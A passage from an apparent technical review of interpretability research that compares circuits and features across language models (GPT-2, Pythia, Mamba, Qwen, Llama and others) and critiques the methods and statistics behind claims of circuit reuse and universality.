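The last column partly reflects terminology. Zhang and colleagues treat negative name movers and copy-suppression heads as separate types, while Tigges and colleagues also use the term copy suppression for the GPT-2 heads that lower the score of the correct name. But the heads also connect to the rest of the circuit differently across models. In GPT-2, they receive the S-inhibition signal, which shifts their attention away from "John" and towards "Mary". In Pythia-160M and CPM, they don't use that signal, and they lower the score of the name that occurs twice. The same kind of head could therefore have opposite effects because of its inputs. CPM has GPT-2's architecture but resembles Pythia in this respect, so architecture alone doesn't determine the effect.

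This helps reconcile the low congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia with the similar roles that other researchers found. The families share the steps of detecting, inhibiting and copying, but differ in at least one connection that affects the answer. Whether that counts as one algorithm or two depends on the level of detail. The low congruity may also reflect differences between the families that are unrelated to IOI.

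Comparisons between studies also have to account for differences in the prompts. GPT-2 small answered nearly all of Wang and colleagues' prompts correctly, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI, so either the prompts or the scoring must have differed considerably.

Someone who extrapolated from GPT-2 to Pythia would correctly expect to find name movers, S-inhibition heads and heads that suppress a name. But the difference in copy suppression would mislead them into expecting Pythia to do better on IOI without its copy-suppression heads, when it should do worse.

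## Circuits compared across architectures and model families

All the models in the IOI comparisons are transformers with attention heads, so their circuits might share steps because of the architecture rather than the task. Researchers can separate these explanations by studying a language model without attention heads. They can also compare newer transformer families, which differ in training data, size and attention design.

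### Features in Pythia and Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of language model that replaces attention with a running memory. Each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token:

$$c_i = \text{SiLU}\big(\text{Conv}(x_i, x_{i-1}, x_{i-2}, x_{i-3})\big), \qquad h_i = F_a(c_i)\circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the layer's input at position $i$, and the convolution combines it with the inputs at the previous three positions. SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The state is $h_i$, the function $F_a$ sets how much of the old state is kept, and $F_b$ sets what the layer adds to the state. Information can therefore move a few tokens through the convolution or a long way through the state.

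Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a Mamba model of 130 million parameters with Pythia-160M. (This is a different group from the one that traced the IOI circuit.) Both models learned from the same dataset and use the same tokenizer, so architecture is the main difference between them. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for every Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Then they repeated the search in two easier cases:

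| Where they looked for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia-160M, trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |

A model compared with itself scores only 0.81 for feature similarity, because two autoencoders trained on the same model learn partly different features. Changing the model's seed lowers the score by 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by a further 0.02. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched features in Mamba about as well as they matched features in the other Pythia model. The results for RWKV-169M, which also lacks standard attention, were similar but slightly lower.

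The true gap between the architectures is probably a little larger than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers with autoencoders, so the search there had twice as many candidates, and having more candidates raises the best match by chance.

The 0.74 is also hard to interpret on its own. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, but most of these were features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Both models receive the same tokens, so they would almost inevitably share such features. Features for broader patterns usually matched at 0.3 to 0.8. As a baseline, Wang, Ge and colleagues compared the two models' individual neurons and found almost no similarity. This shows that neurons are a poor unit for the comparison, but not how well the autoencoders' features would match by chance. Running the same search on an untrained model would show how much of the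 0.74 comes from the tokens alone.

Matching features were usually at about the same relative depth in both models. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers would most often match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

### Induction without attention heads

To continue "A B … A", a transformer uses one head to record at B that A came before it, and an induction head to look B up from the second A. Wang, Ge and colleagues used path patching to find out how Mamba does the same job:

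1. At the token after B, the convolution in layer 17 blends the inputs from A and B.
2. The layer writes the result into its state.
3. At the second A, the model reads from the state, and the logit of B rises.

They tested each step on prompts in which the two A's were 8 to 128 tokens apart. Replacing the layer 17 state just before the second A with the state from a prompt that had a different B lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10. Replacing any other layer's state had an effect of at most 2.2. They also replaced what the convolution passes on, one position at a time. This mattered only at the token right after B, where it lowered the logit by 9 to 17.

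They name layer 20 as a weaker second contributor. But in their figures, layer 12 mattered more than layer 20 when the A's were 64 or 128 tokens apart, so Mamba may do part of the task differently over long distances.

The structural difference they report is the "off-by-one" motif. A transformer stores the link between A and B at B, but Mamba stores it one token later. The delay seems unnecessary, since Mamba's convolution at B already covers both tokens. They saw the same delay on IOI, where information about each name entered the state one token after the name. They don't know what causes the delay.

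They conclude that the two architectures run the same algorithm, but acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively. The conclusion seems fair if "the same algorithm" means linking each token to the one before it and looking up that link later. The components don't correspond, because Mamba links the tokens with a convolution where a transformer uses an attention head.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) gives more evidence for the convolution's role. It tested several architectures on associative recall, a synthetic task in which a model is given a key and must recall the value that appeared next to it earlier. Mamba did nearly as well as a transformer, and it performed induction through its short convolutions. On a related task, Mamba could still learn induction without the convolutions, in a form closer to attention. So even within one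 architecture, how a model links the key and value depends on which parts it has.

### Comparing two numbers

Transformers from different families can also solve a task with different components. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and checked whether "Yes" or "No" had the higher logit. Each model was right at least 98% of the time. To corrupt a prompt, they swapped the two numbers, which reverses the correct answer and changes nothing else.

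They patched one head at a time at the last position and measured how much of the lost logit difference each patch restored. They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to look for the layer where prompts with the answer "Yes" first separate from those with the answer "No".

| Model | Best head, share restored | Second-best head | Where the answers separate |
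|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1, 32% | 17.11, 28% | After layer 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5, 37% | 24.7, 20% | After layer 24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5, 33% | 23.0, 17% | After layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15, 22% | 20.1, 13% | After layer 18 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15.4, 23% | 13.21, 9% | By layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 25.8, 8% | 38.14, 7% | Partly by layer 18 |

In the Qwen models, one or two later heads appear to write the answer into the residual stream. This is clearest in the 3B model, where head 20.12 feeds both 24.5 and 24.7. Head 24.5 contributes most to a neuron in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 to a neuron in layer 31 that promotes "No". Adding or subtracting the main direction of either head's output shifted the model's preference roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted, and often reversed its answer.

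Qwen3-1.7B has a similar arrangement, with one earlier head feeding the two that matter most. The evidence for this branching is much weaker in the larger Qwen models. The strongest connection reported for Qwen3-4B had an effect of 0.02, compared with 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B. The list of connections for the 4B model also has head 22.6 in place of 22.5, the head that stood out in the patching results, so a labelling error may explain the low figure.

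In Llama and Gemma, the answers had already separated before the layer with the best head, so that head seems to pass on a signal from earlier components. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these two models spread the computation over many heads. Gemma's low scores support this, but the case for Llama is weaker, because its best head restored 2.6 times as much as the next one, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama differs from the Qwen models mainly in its early separation, and principal component analysis is a weak test for that. The first two components miss any signal along a direction with less variation, so the Qwen models may also have computed the answer earlier than it seems. A linear classifier trained on the same activations would settle whether they did.

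Besides being from outside the Qwen family, the two exceptions are the largest models in the set and, unlike the Qwen models, had further training to follow instructions.

The study's most general finding is that all six models were sensitive to the first digit of each number. Models could easily share this sensitivity, because two random four-digit numbers start with different digits about 89% of the time, so comparing the first digits is enough to answer most of the prompts. A harder set of pairs with the same first digit, such as 1923 and 1987, might reveal more differences between the models or fewer.

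Results were equally mixed for another arithmetic task, modular arithmetic. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for this task in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models were 52% to 82% similar in structure, and cautions that this is too little to claim that motifs are universal. Judging how much sharing these percentages represent requires knowing how similar two unrelated circuits of the same sizes would be.

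### Which head a model can least afford to lose

Another way to compare model families is to find which attention heads hurt performance most when removed. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) did this for IOI in three models that almost always rank the right name above the wrong one. The most important heads were previous-token heads in Pythia 1B and S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token, the most important were name movers, as in GPT-2 small. The paper concludes that researchers can reuse the search procedure on a new model but have to find the circuit again.

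That is sensible advice, but the result doesn't show that the models use different algorithms. Previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers each perform a step in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses. If a model has backups for one step, removing the heads that usually perform it does little harm, and some other step looks more important. Two models could run the same steps and differ only in which ones have backups.

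### Attention heads that share keys and values

The same problem affects the bolder claim in *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) that the type of attention a model uses is a better predictor than its size of how concentrated its circuits are.

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries and keys, and its own values, which are what it extracts from the tokens it attends to. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share one set of keys and values:

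$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}, \qquad r = \frac{h}{n_{kv}}$$

Here $h$ is the number of query heads in a layer, $n_{kv}$ is the number of shared key-value heads, and $d$ is the size of each head's vectors. The brackets round down. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so $r = 6$. Query heads 0 to 5 use one set of keys and values, and query heads 6 to 11 use the other.

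Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. For factual recall, he tested each model on facts such as the capital of France, first using all the facts it knew and then only those that all three models in its family knew.

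| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen models break after 1 to 6 ablations and the Pythia models after 2 to 135. Venkatesh infers that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in one or two heads and makes large models easier to interpret.

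The counts aren't in the same unit, however. An ablation in a Qwen model removes a key-value head and all six or seven query heads that use it. That is half of a layer's attention in the two smaller Qwen models, whereas an ablation in Pythia-1.4B removes a sixteenth. In each Qwen model, the five heads listed as most important for IOI all belong to the same group, so they represent one ablation. On induction, six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could remove as many as 42 query heads, more than the 28 that Pythia-6.9B lost. A fair comparison would remove single query heads in Qwen, or groups of six or seven in Pythia.

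### The jump to layer 0

Venkatesh also reports an abrupt change in the Qwen2.5 models, which he calls a phase transition. In the 0.5B model, the most important head for factual recall is in layer 4, and removing the attention in layer 0 reduces the model's accuracy by 36%. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important head is in layer 0, and removing that layer's attention reduces accuracy by 97% and 93%, respectively. On IOI, the most important head moves from layer 23 to layer 0 over the same range of sizes.

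This describes a change in location, not concentration, because the table gives one ablation for each of the three sizes. The paper's text contradicts the table by giving eight for the 0.5B model. Three sizes, with only one below the supposed threshold, are also too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

More importantly, the layer 0 heads may not belong to a circuit for either task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 0.6 ranked first for both IOI and factual recall, and in the 7B model the top heads for the two tasks share one key-value head. Every later layer depends on layer 0's output, so removing a quarter or half of its attention could disrupt the model on almost any text, including the text used for these tasks. On IOI, removing the top head in the 1.5B model moved the logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03, whereas it should have ended up near zero if the model had only lost information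 about the names.

As a control, Venkatesh removed random heads from the middle layers, which did no damage. So not just any ablation breaks the task, but layer 0 may still be needed for everything the model does. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text after the layer 0 ablation would help show whether the ablation disrupts a circuit for this task or damages the model in general.

### What two families can say about attention type

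Even with a fair unit of ablation, comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5 couldn't isolate the effect of attention type, because the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Testing three sizes per family doesn't help, because models in the same family share all of these, so the comparison has only two data points, one per family. Venkatesh also gave the two families different prompts for factual recall, a sentence to complete for Pythia and a question to answer for Qwen.

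He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of architecture and training, but considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation. Training matched models with and without grouped-query attention could separate the two effects.

Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also use grouped-query attention, but Bhardia and colleagues found the number-comparison signal less localized in these models than in Qwen. If that holds up, concentrated circuits may be a trait of Qwen models rather than of grouped-query attention. This is only a hint, because the two studies used different tasks and methods.

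### Grammar concepts in two code models

Most of these studies test whether two models share one circuit. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, instead tested whether the same concepts are special in two models trained to write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The concepts were 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust, such as loops and import statements.

For each concept, the method works as follows:

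1. Write 50 prompts that contain the concept and vary everything else. For a Python loop, the prompts might loop over a list, a dictionary or a range.
2. Record the MLP activations at the last token in every layer, and count a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5 or below −0.5.
3. Keep the set $A$ of neurons that are active on all the prompts.
4. Do the same with prompts that contain the keyword in some other role, for instance the word "for" in a comment, to get a set $B$.
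5. Compute the concept fraction, the share of $A$ that is not in $B$:

$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

A high fraction means many of the neurons respond to the construct, not just to the word. Wilam calls these sets circuits, although they contain only neurons, not connections between them.

Concept fractions were moderately correlated between the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. They peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen (roughly 60% to 70% of the way through) and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek (roughly 20%). The circuits also built up differently across layers. For six Python keywords, including "import" and "break", Qwen's sets were already large in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew steadily. Wilam concludes that models share what they represent but not where or how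 they process it.

The fixed threshold makes the second half of that conclusion uncertain. If activations in DeepSeek's early layers are smaller than in Qwen's, few neurons there will exceed 0.5, whatever they respond to. The threshold does affect the results, since the concept fractions were close to zero at 0.1, and almost every neuron in Qwen's late layers exceeds even 0.5. Setting the threshold relative to typical activations in each layer would be a better way to compare depth.

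The agreement on concepts is less sensitive to the threshold because it is based on ranks within each model. But both models were tested on the same prompts, and some keywords are easier than the rest to tell apart from their other uses. The models might rank the concepts similarly because of these differences between prompts, even if they learned nothing similar about code. Running an untrained model on the same prompts would show how much of the correlation comes from the prompts.

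Wilam tested whether the neurons affect predictions only for Python in Qwen. Of the seven concepts in his results, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly and "break" failed. He acknowledges that two models are too few to attribute the differences to architecture, training data or seed. He predicts that if a third model's concept fractions peak early, its circuits should also build up smoothly, and it should share more neurons between Python and Rust, as DeepSeek does.

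### Learning to predict one model's circuit from another's

Because the same component can sit anywhere in two models, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to learn the correspondence. Their method (DFA) takes a circuit from a small source model and predicts which components matter in a larger target model:

1. Score every head and MLP block in the source model with a gradient-based method. This gives a list of scores $s_S$.
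2. Multiply the scores by a matrix $W$, which has one row per source component and one column per target component. Squeeze each result to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function $\sigma$ to get a mask $m = \sigma(s_S W)$.
3. Run the target model on a corrupted prompt, but set each component's activation to a blend of its clean and corrupted values:

$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j\, A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_j)\, A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

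4. Adjust $W$ so that the output comes closer to the output on the clean prompt, with a penalty on the average size of the mask. Without the penalty, $W$ could simply restore everything.

Training never uses the target model's circuit. Once $W$ is trained, the researchers can predict a circuit for a new task from the source model's scores alone.

They tested this on IOI, multiple-choice questions, addition, subtraction and two sets of school science questions. To score a predicted circuit, they kept a growing share of the top-ranked components and measured the area under the faithfulness curve. A matrix with random values scored about 0.25.

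Circuits transferred from Llama 3 1B to 3B averaged 0.44 on tasks not used to train $W$, compared with 0.38 for circuits extracted directly from the 3B model. Scrambling the source scores reduced the transferred circuits' average to 0.30, and shuffling the columns of $W$ reduced it to 0.27. A fixed rule that matched components by relative depth scored 0.25, no better than random. So the method needs both the source model's scores and the learned correspondence.

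None of the controls gave $W$ the source scores for a different task. Some components matter for nearly everything a model does, and $W$ might have learned mainly to match those. If scores for IOI predicted the subtraction circuit just as well, the method would be transferring the general importance of components rather than a circuit.

Direct extraction was also fairly easy to beat for this pair. On IOI, addition and subtraction, the circuits extracted directly from the 3B model scored 0.25 to 0.28, hardly better than random. In Shao and colleagues' own results, direct extraction averaged 0.31 on the 1B model, 0.38 on the 3B model and 0.73 on the 8B model, which is evidence against their suggestion that small models give cleaner signals than large ones.

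Where direct extraction works well, DFA scores far lower. The next table gives the scores for multiple-choice questions, using the best of the three training regimes for each pair. The last column gives DFA's gain over random as a share of direct extraction's gain over random.

| Source and target | Random | DFA | Direct extraction | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
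| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues instead divide the DFA score by the direct score, which gives 28% to 33% for the Qwen pairs. But random matrices would score over 20% on that measure, so the Qwen results show very little transfer.

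They say transfer weakens as the size gap grows. But within Llama, the DFA score on this task is about the same for all three pairs, and nearly all of the apparent decline comes from the direct score, which doubles between the 3B and 8B targets. The Qwen pairs don't fit the size explanation either, since the pair with the widest gap has the best result. The shift to layer 0 that Venkatesh reports between Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B can't explain the failures, because transfer from 1.5B to 3B is just as poor.

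Two models can share a circuit even when transfer between them fails. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), but when Shao and colleagues transferred IOI from small to medium, DFA scored 0.22 to 0.25, no better than random. Direct extraction scored 1.42. They also paired models only within the same family, so they did not test whether a circuit in Llama can predict one in Qwen.

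## Reuse across tasks and languages inside one model, by model size

Researchers can study reuse within one model without matching components between models. Reuse could rise or fall with model size, because a larger model might run more tasks and languages through the same components or might have room for a separate circuit for each.

### Two tasks in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task about coloured objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then ask what colour the pencil is. One solved example comes first, so that the model answers with a colour. GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters. Path patching suggested these steps:

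1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the word has occurred before.
2. At the end of the prompt, content-gatherer heads attend to the object in the question and steer the mover heads towards its colour.
3. The mover heads copy that colour to the output.

The first and last steps use mostly the same heads as IOI. In the middle step, the content gatherers steer the mover heads towards the right colour, whereas the S-inhibition heads in IOI steer them away from the wrong name.

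Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of patching and report that the IOI and coloured-objects circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Of the other seven, three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover appear only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers appear only in the coloured-objects circuit. The 32 heads are therefore all the heads in either circuit, so 0.78 is a Jaccard index. Two random circuits of this size in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, would have an index of about 0.04.

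They also traced two tasks that they expected to work differently. The Greater-Than circuit had 18 components and shared four with the coloured-objects circuit and three with the IOI circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 and shared four with each. These overlaps of 17% to 25% look low partly because nine components in each of these two circuits are MLP blocks, which could not count as shared because the researchers had patched only attention heads for IOI and coloured objects. Among attention heads alone, the overlap is three or four out of nine for Greater-Than and four out of seven for capitals, or 0.09 to 0.13 in Jaccard terms. This is still much lower than the overlap between IOI and coloured objects.

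An intervention gave better evidence of reuse than the head counts. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its S-inhibition heads were active on these prompts but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Intervening on the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, but some of that gain doesn't depend on the circuit, because this head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Changing only the S-inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

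The experimenters had to supply the wrong colours, so the model can't do this unaided. But the connection between S-inhibition heads and mover heads works on text that looks nothing like an IOI prompt.

The study also complicates the comparison between GPT-2 and Pythia, because the suppressing heads differ within the GPT-2 family much as they do between GPT-2 small and Pythia. Unlike the negative movers in GPT-2 small, the one in GPT-2 medium attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit, which helps the model. This head has a larger effect on IOI than any other.

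### The same roles in different heads

Merullo and colleagues did only the first stage of patching on GPT-2 large (about 770 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion). They ranked heads by their direct effect on the logits and compared the top ten for each task. The tasks shared five of the ten heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Random selection would give an average of 0.14 shared heads in GPT-2 large and 0.08 in GPT-2 XL, so the overlap is far above chance only in GPT-2 large. These results aren't directly comparable with the 78% from GPT-2 medium, which covers every stage of the circuit.

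Five of the ten most important IOI heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role on both tasks, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover, but none of the five was among the ten most important heads for coloured objects. When many heads do similar work, small differences in effect determine which ones rank in the top ten, and ten heads are only 0.8% of those in GPT-2 XL. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more routes through the network, which makes two tasks less likely to use exactly the same heads.

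This comparison covers two tasks and one model per size, so it is weak evidence of a trend. It shows that positional reuse can disappear while some functional reuse remains, so a falling Jaccard index wouldn't establish that larger models keep their tasks more separate.

### Circuits that are consistent but not specific

A component that appears in the circuits for two tasks may perform a step that both need, or it may be necessary for almost anything the model does. To tell these apart, Li and Subramani tested whether the same components recur across prompts for one task and whether they are specific to that task. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, which were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard halves of a set of school science questions called ARC.

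They measured consistency over 1,000 prompts per task. If $C_i$ is the top-scoring 10% of components on prompt $i$, and $S$ is the task's circuit (the components in at least half of these sets), reuse is the average share of a prompt's components that belong to the circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

For specificity, they set a circuit's components to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and there are $T$ tasks, the specificity gap is

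$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit does no more harm than ablating another task's circuit. They repeated all this with single MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks.

| Unit and scoring method | Median reuse across prompts | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
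| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of components are consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of neurons are specific but hardly consistent. The average gap of 5.4 points in the second row comes almost entirely from the two Gemma 2 models, which each had a gap of about 13 points. In the other three models, the gap was within about one point of zero.

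EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more (a Jaccard index of 0.56) than the two methods' circuits for a single task (0.23). Overlap between tasks can therefore reflect which components a method tends to select as much as what the tasks share.

Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that addition didn't share with another task, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the remaining tasks, ablating the unshared components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

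Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies, including Merullo and colleagues', were too quick to treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. This criticism is fair if the 78% overlap is considered alone. It applies less to the intervention, in which changing particular heads changed later heads as the proposed algorithm predicts.

### Why a shared MLP block says little

Much of the reuse that Li and Subramani measured comes from MLP blocks. A model has only one MLP block per layer, so a circuit that contains 10% of all components can include nearly every MLP block. On addition, the circuit for an average prompt in Llama-3.2-3B had 70 components, 28 of which were MLP blocks. The model has 28 layers, so the circuit for practically every prompt included every MLP block.

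Attention heads were more selective. The task's circuit contained 29 heads and the average prompt's circuit had 42, so at most 69% of an average prompt's heads belonged to the task's circuit. That is still far above chance. Those 42 heads are only 6% of the model's heads, so if heads were selected at random, almost none would appear in half of the prompts.

In Gemma 2 2B, the small number of MLP blocks guarantees both high reuse and high overlap between tasks. If the method chose 24 of the 26 blocks at random for each prompt, every block would be chosen for about 92% of prompts, so the task's circuit would include all 26 and reuse would be 100%. Li and Subramani found identical circuits for Boolean logic and IOI in the Gemma 2 models.

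This also helps explain the lack of specificity. A model with most of its MLP blocks set to zero should struggle with any task, so ablating one task's circuit will do similar harm to all of them. Li and Subramani draw their random controls from outside the circuit, but the circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains every MLP block, so the controls can't match the circuit's mix of heads and blocks.

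Even where selection isn't forced, a whole block is too large a unit to identify a mechanism. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons. If one task depended on 100 of them and another task on a different 100, a comparison of whole blocks would still count the block as shared. The results for neurons suggest that something like this happens. Circuits made of neurons had a Jaccard index of at most 0.19 between tasks in every model, except for the two halves of ARC, where it was 0.35 to 0.56.

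However, low overlap between neurons doesn't establish that two tasks have different mechanisms. Prompts for the same task also have few neurons in common, so the neurons may vary with the words in the prompt while the computation stays the same. Comparing features instead of neurons increased reuse only a little. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had an average reuse of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits.

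The components that all six tasks share seem to do general work. In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG identified 17 of them, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head puts 76% of its attention on the token that marks the beginning of the text, which many researchers interpret as a way for a head to do nothing. Another puts 74% on the body of the prompt, much of it on the digits in addition and the names in IOI. This head might well perform a common step, such as fetching the relevant items from the prompt, but its attention pattern doesn't show what it does with them.

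Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable reading of their results. Models may combine general-purpose parts instead of forming a separate circuit for each task, and this might help them generalise. If so, the shared core would be worth studying for its own sake. The ablations don't show whether the core performs reusable steps or only keeps the residual stream in a form that later layers can use.

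### Model size and training time in the task data

Models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters span too narrow a range to reveal an effect of size, but they show how one could appear by accident. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of components their circuits share divided by the number in either circuit. When each circuit contained 10% of the model's components, the overlap was 83% and 88% in the two Gemma 2 models and 45% to 49% in the Llama and Qwen models. This difference may have little to do with how the models organise their tasks, because MLP blocks can fill more of the circuit in some models than in others. A 10% circuit has 24 components in Gemma 2 2B, so MLP blocks can fill all of it. In Qwen3-4B it has 119, and the model's 36 MLP blocks can fill at most 30%.

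Larger models in a family often have more attention heads per layer. If the MLP blocks are the most widely reused components, they will take up a shrinking part of a circuit defined as a fixed percentage of components, and the overlap between tasks will fall even if nothing else changes. The fall will slow as the blocks' share approaches zero, which could look like saturation. Reporting the overlap separately for heads and MLP blocks would avoid this problem.

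Li and Subramani also measured reuse in OLMo-2-1B (1.2 billion parameters) during its training on about 4 trillion tokens. They used a stricter rule here, counting only components that appeared for at least 95% of prompts. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and fell mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, it was 19% to 26% on IOI, 7% to 19% on addition and 15% or less on the other tasks.

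The results for addition, ARC and the colour question are weak evidence that the model learns to handle different prompts in different ways. Its accuracy on those tasks stayed near chance for most of that stage, and a circuit for a task the model can't do describes very little. IOI is more informative, since its circuit was necessary for the task from 9 billion tokens until the end of the stage. A short final stage on selected data then raised accuracy on the colour question from 38% to 98%. Reuse rose to 30–33% on that task but fell to 7% on IOI, so the trend can differ between tasks even within a single model.

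### Grammar in a base and a large encoder

Reuse can also be tested across languages, because a model may have to perform the same grammatical operation in each of them. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) studied 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, such as number, gender and tense. The models were encoders, which read a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. Two of them, XLM-R-base and XLM-R-large, were trained on the same text and have about 270 million and 550 million parameters.

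For each language and category, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the category from a word's representation in the model's last layer. They then searched for the 50 dimensions most useful to the probe, adding one at a time. They call these dimensions neurons, but the dimensions are entries in the layer's output vector, not the MLP neurons discussed above. On average, two languages shared about 20% of their 50 dimensions.

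The overlap was generally lower in XLM-R-large than in XLM-R-base. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that a small model has to compress its knowledge and so reuses the same dimensions across languages, while a larger one can use different dimensions for different languages. If so, reuse across languages should fall as models grow, at least at first.

Part of the drop is due to chance, because the large model has more dimensions. Two random sets of 50 would overlap by 6.5% in the base model, which has 768 dimensions, and by 4.9% in the large one, which has 1,024. The study's significance tests are also more mixed than its conclusion suggests. The next table gives the share of language pairs whose overlap was significantly above chance, for the six categories with the most pairs.

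| Category | Language pairs | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 861 | 27% | 70% |
| Number | 666 | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 18% | 17% |
| Person | 276 | 25% | 13% |

The share of language pairs with significant overlap fell from the base model to the large one in 11 of the 14 categories, rose in two, and stayed at zero in one that had only a single pair. The two categories where it rose have by far the most pairs, so the share across all 3,196 comparisons rose from about 30% to about 42%. Reuse therefore falls with size if one gives equal weight to each category, but rises if one gives equal weight to each language pair. The pooled rise isn't strong evidence of greater sharing, because the lower chance level in the large model makes it easier for a given overlap to reach significance.

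The search might also underestimate reuse in wider models. If several dimensions carry nearly the same information, the probe can work with only one of them, and slight differences in the data determine which one the search selects. Larger models probably have more of these near-duplicates. A model could therefore use the same feature, spread over many dimensions, for two languages, and the search could still return different lists of 50 dimensions.

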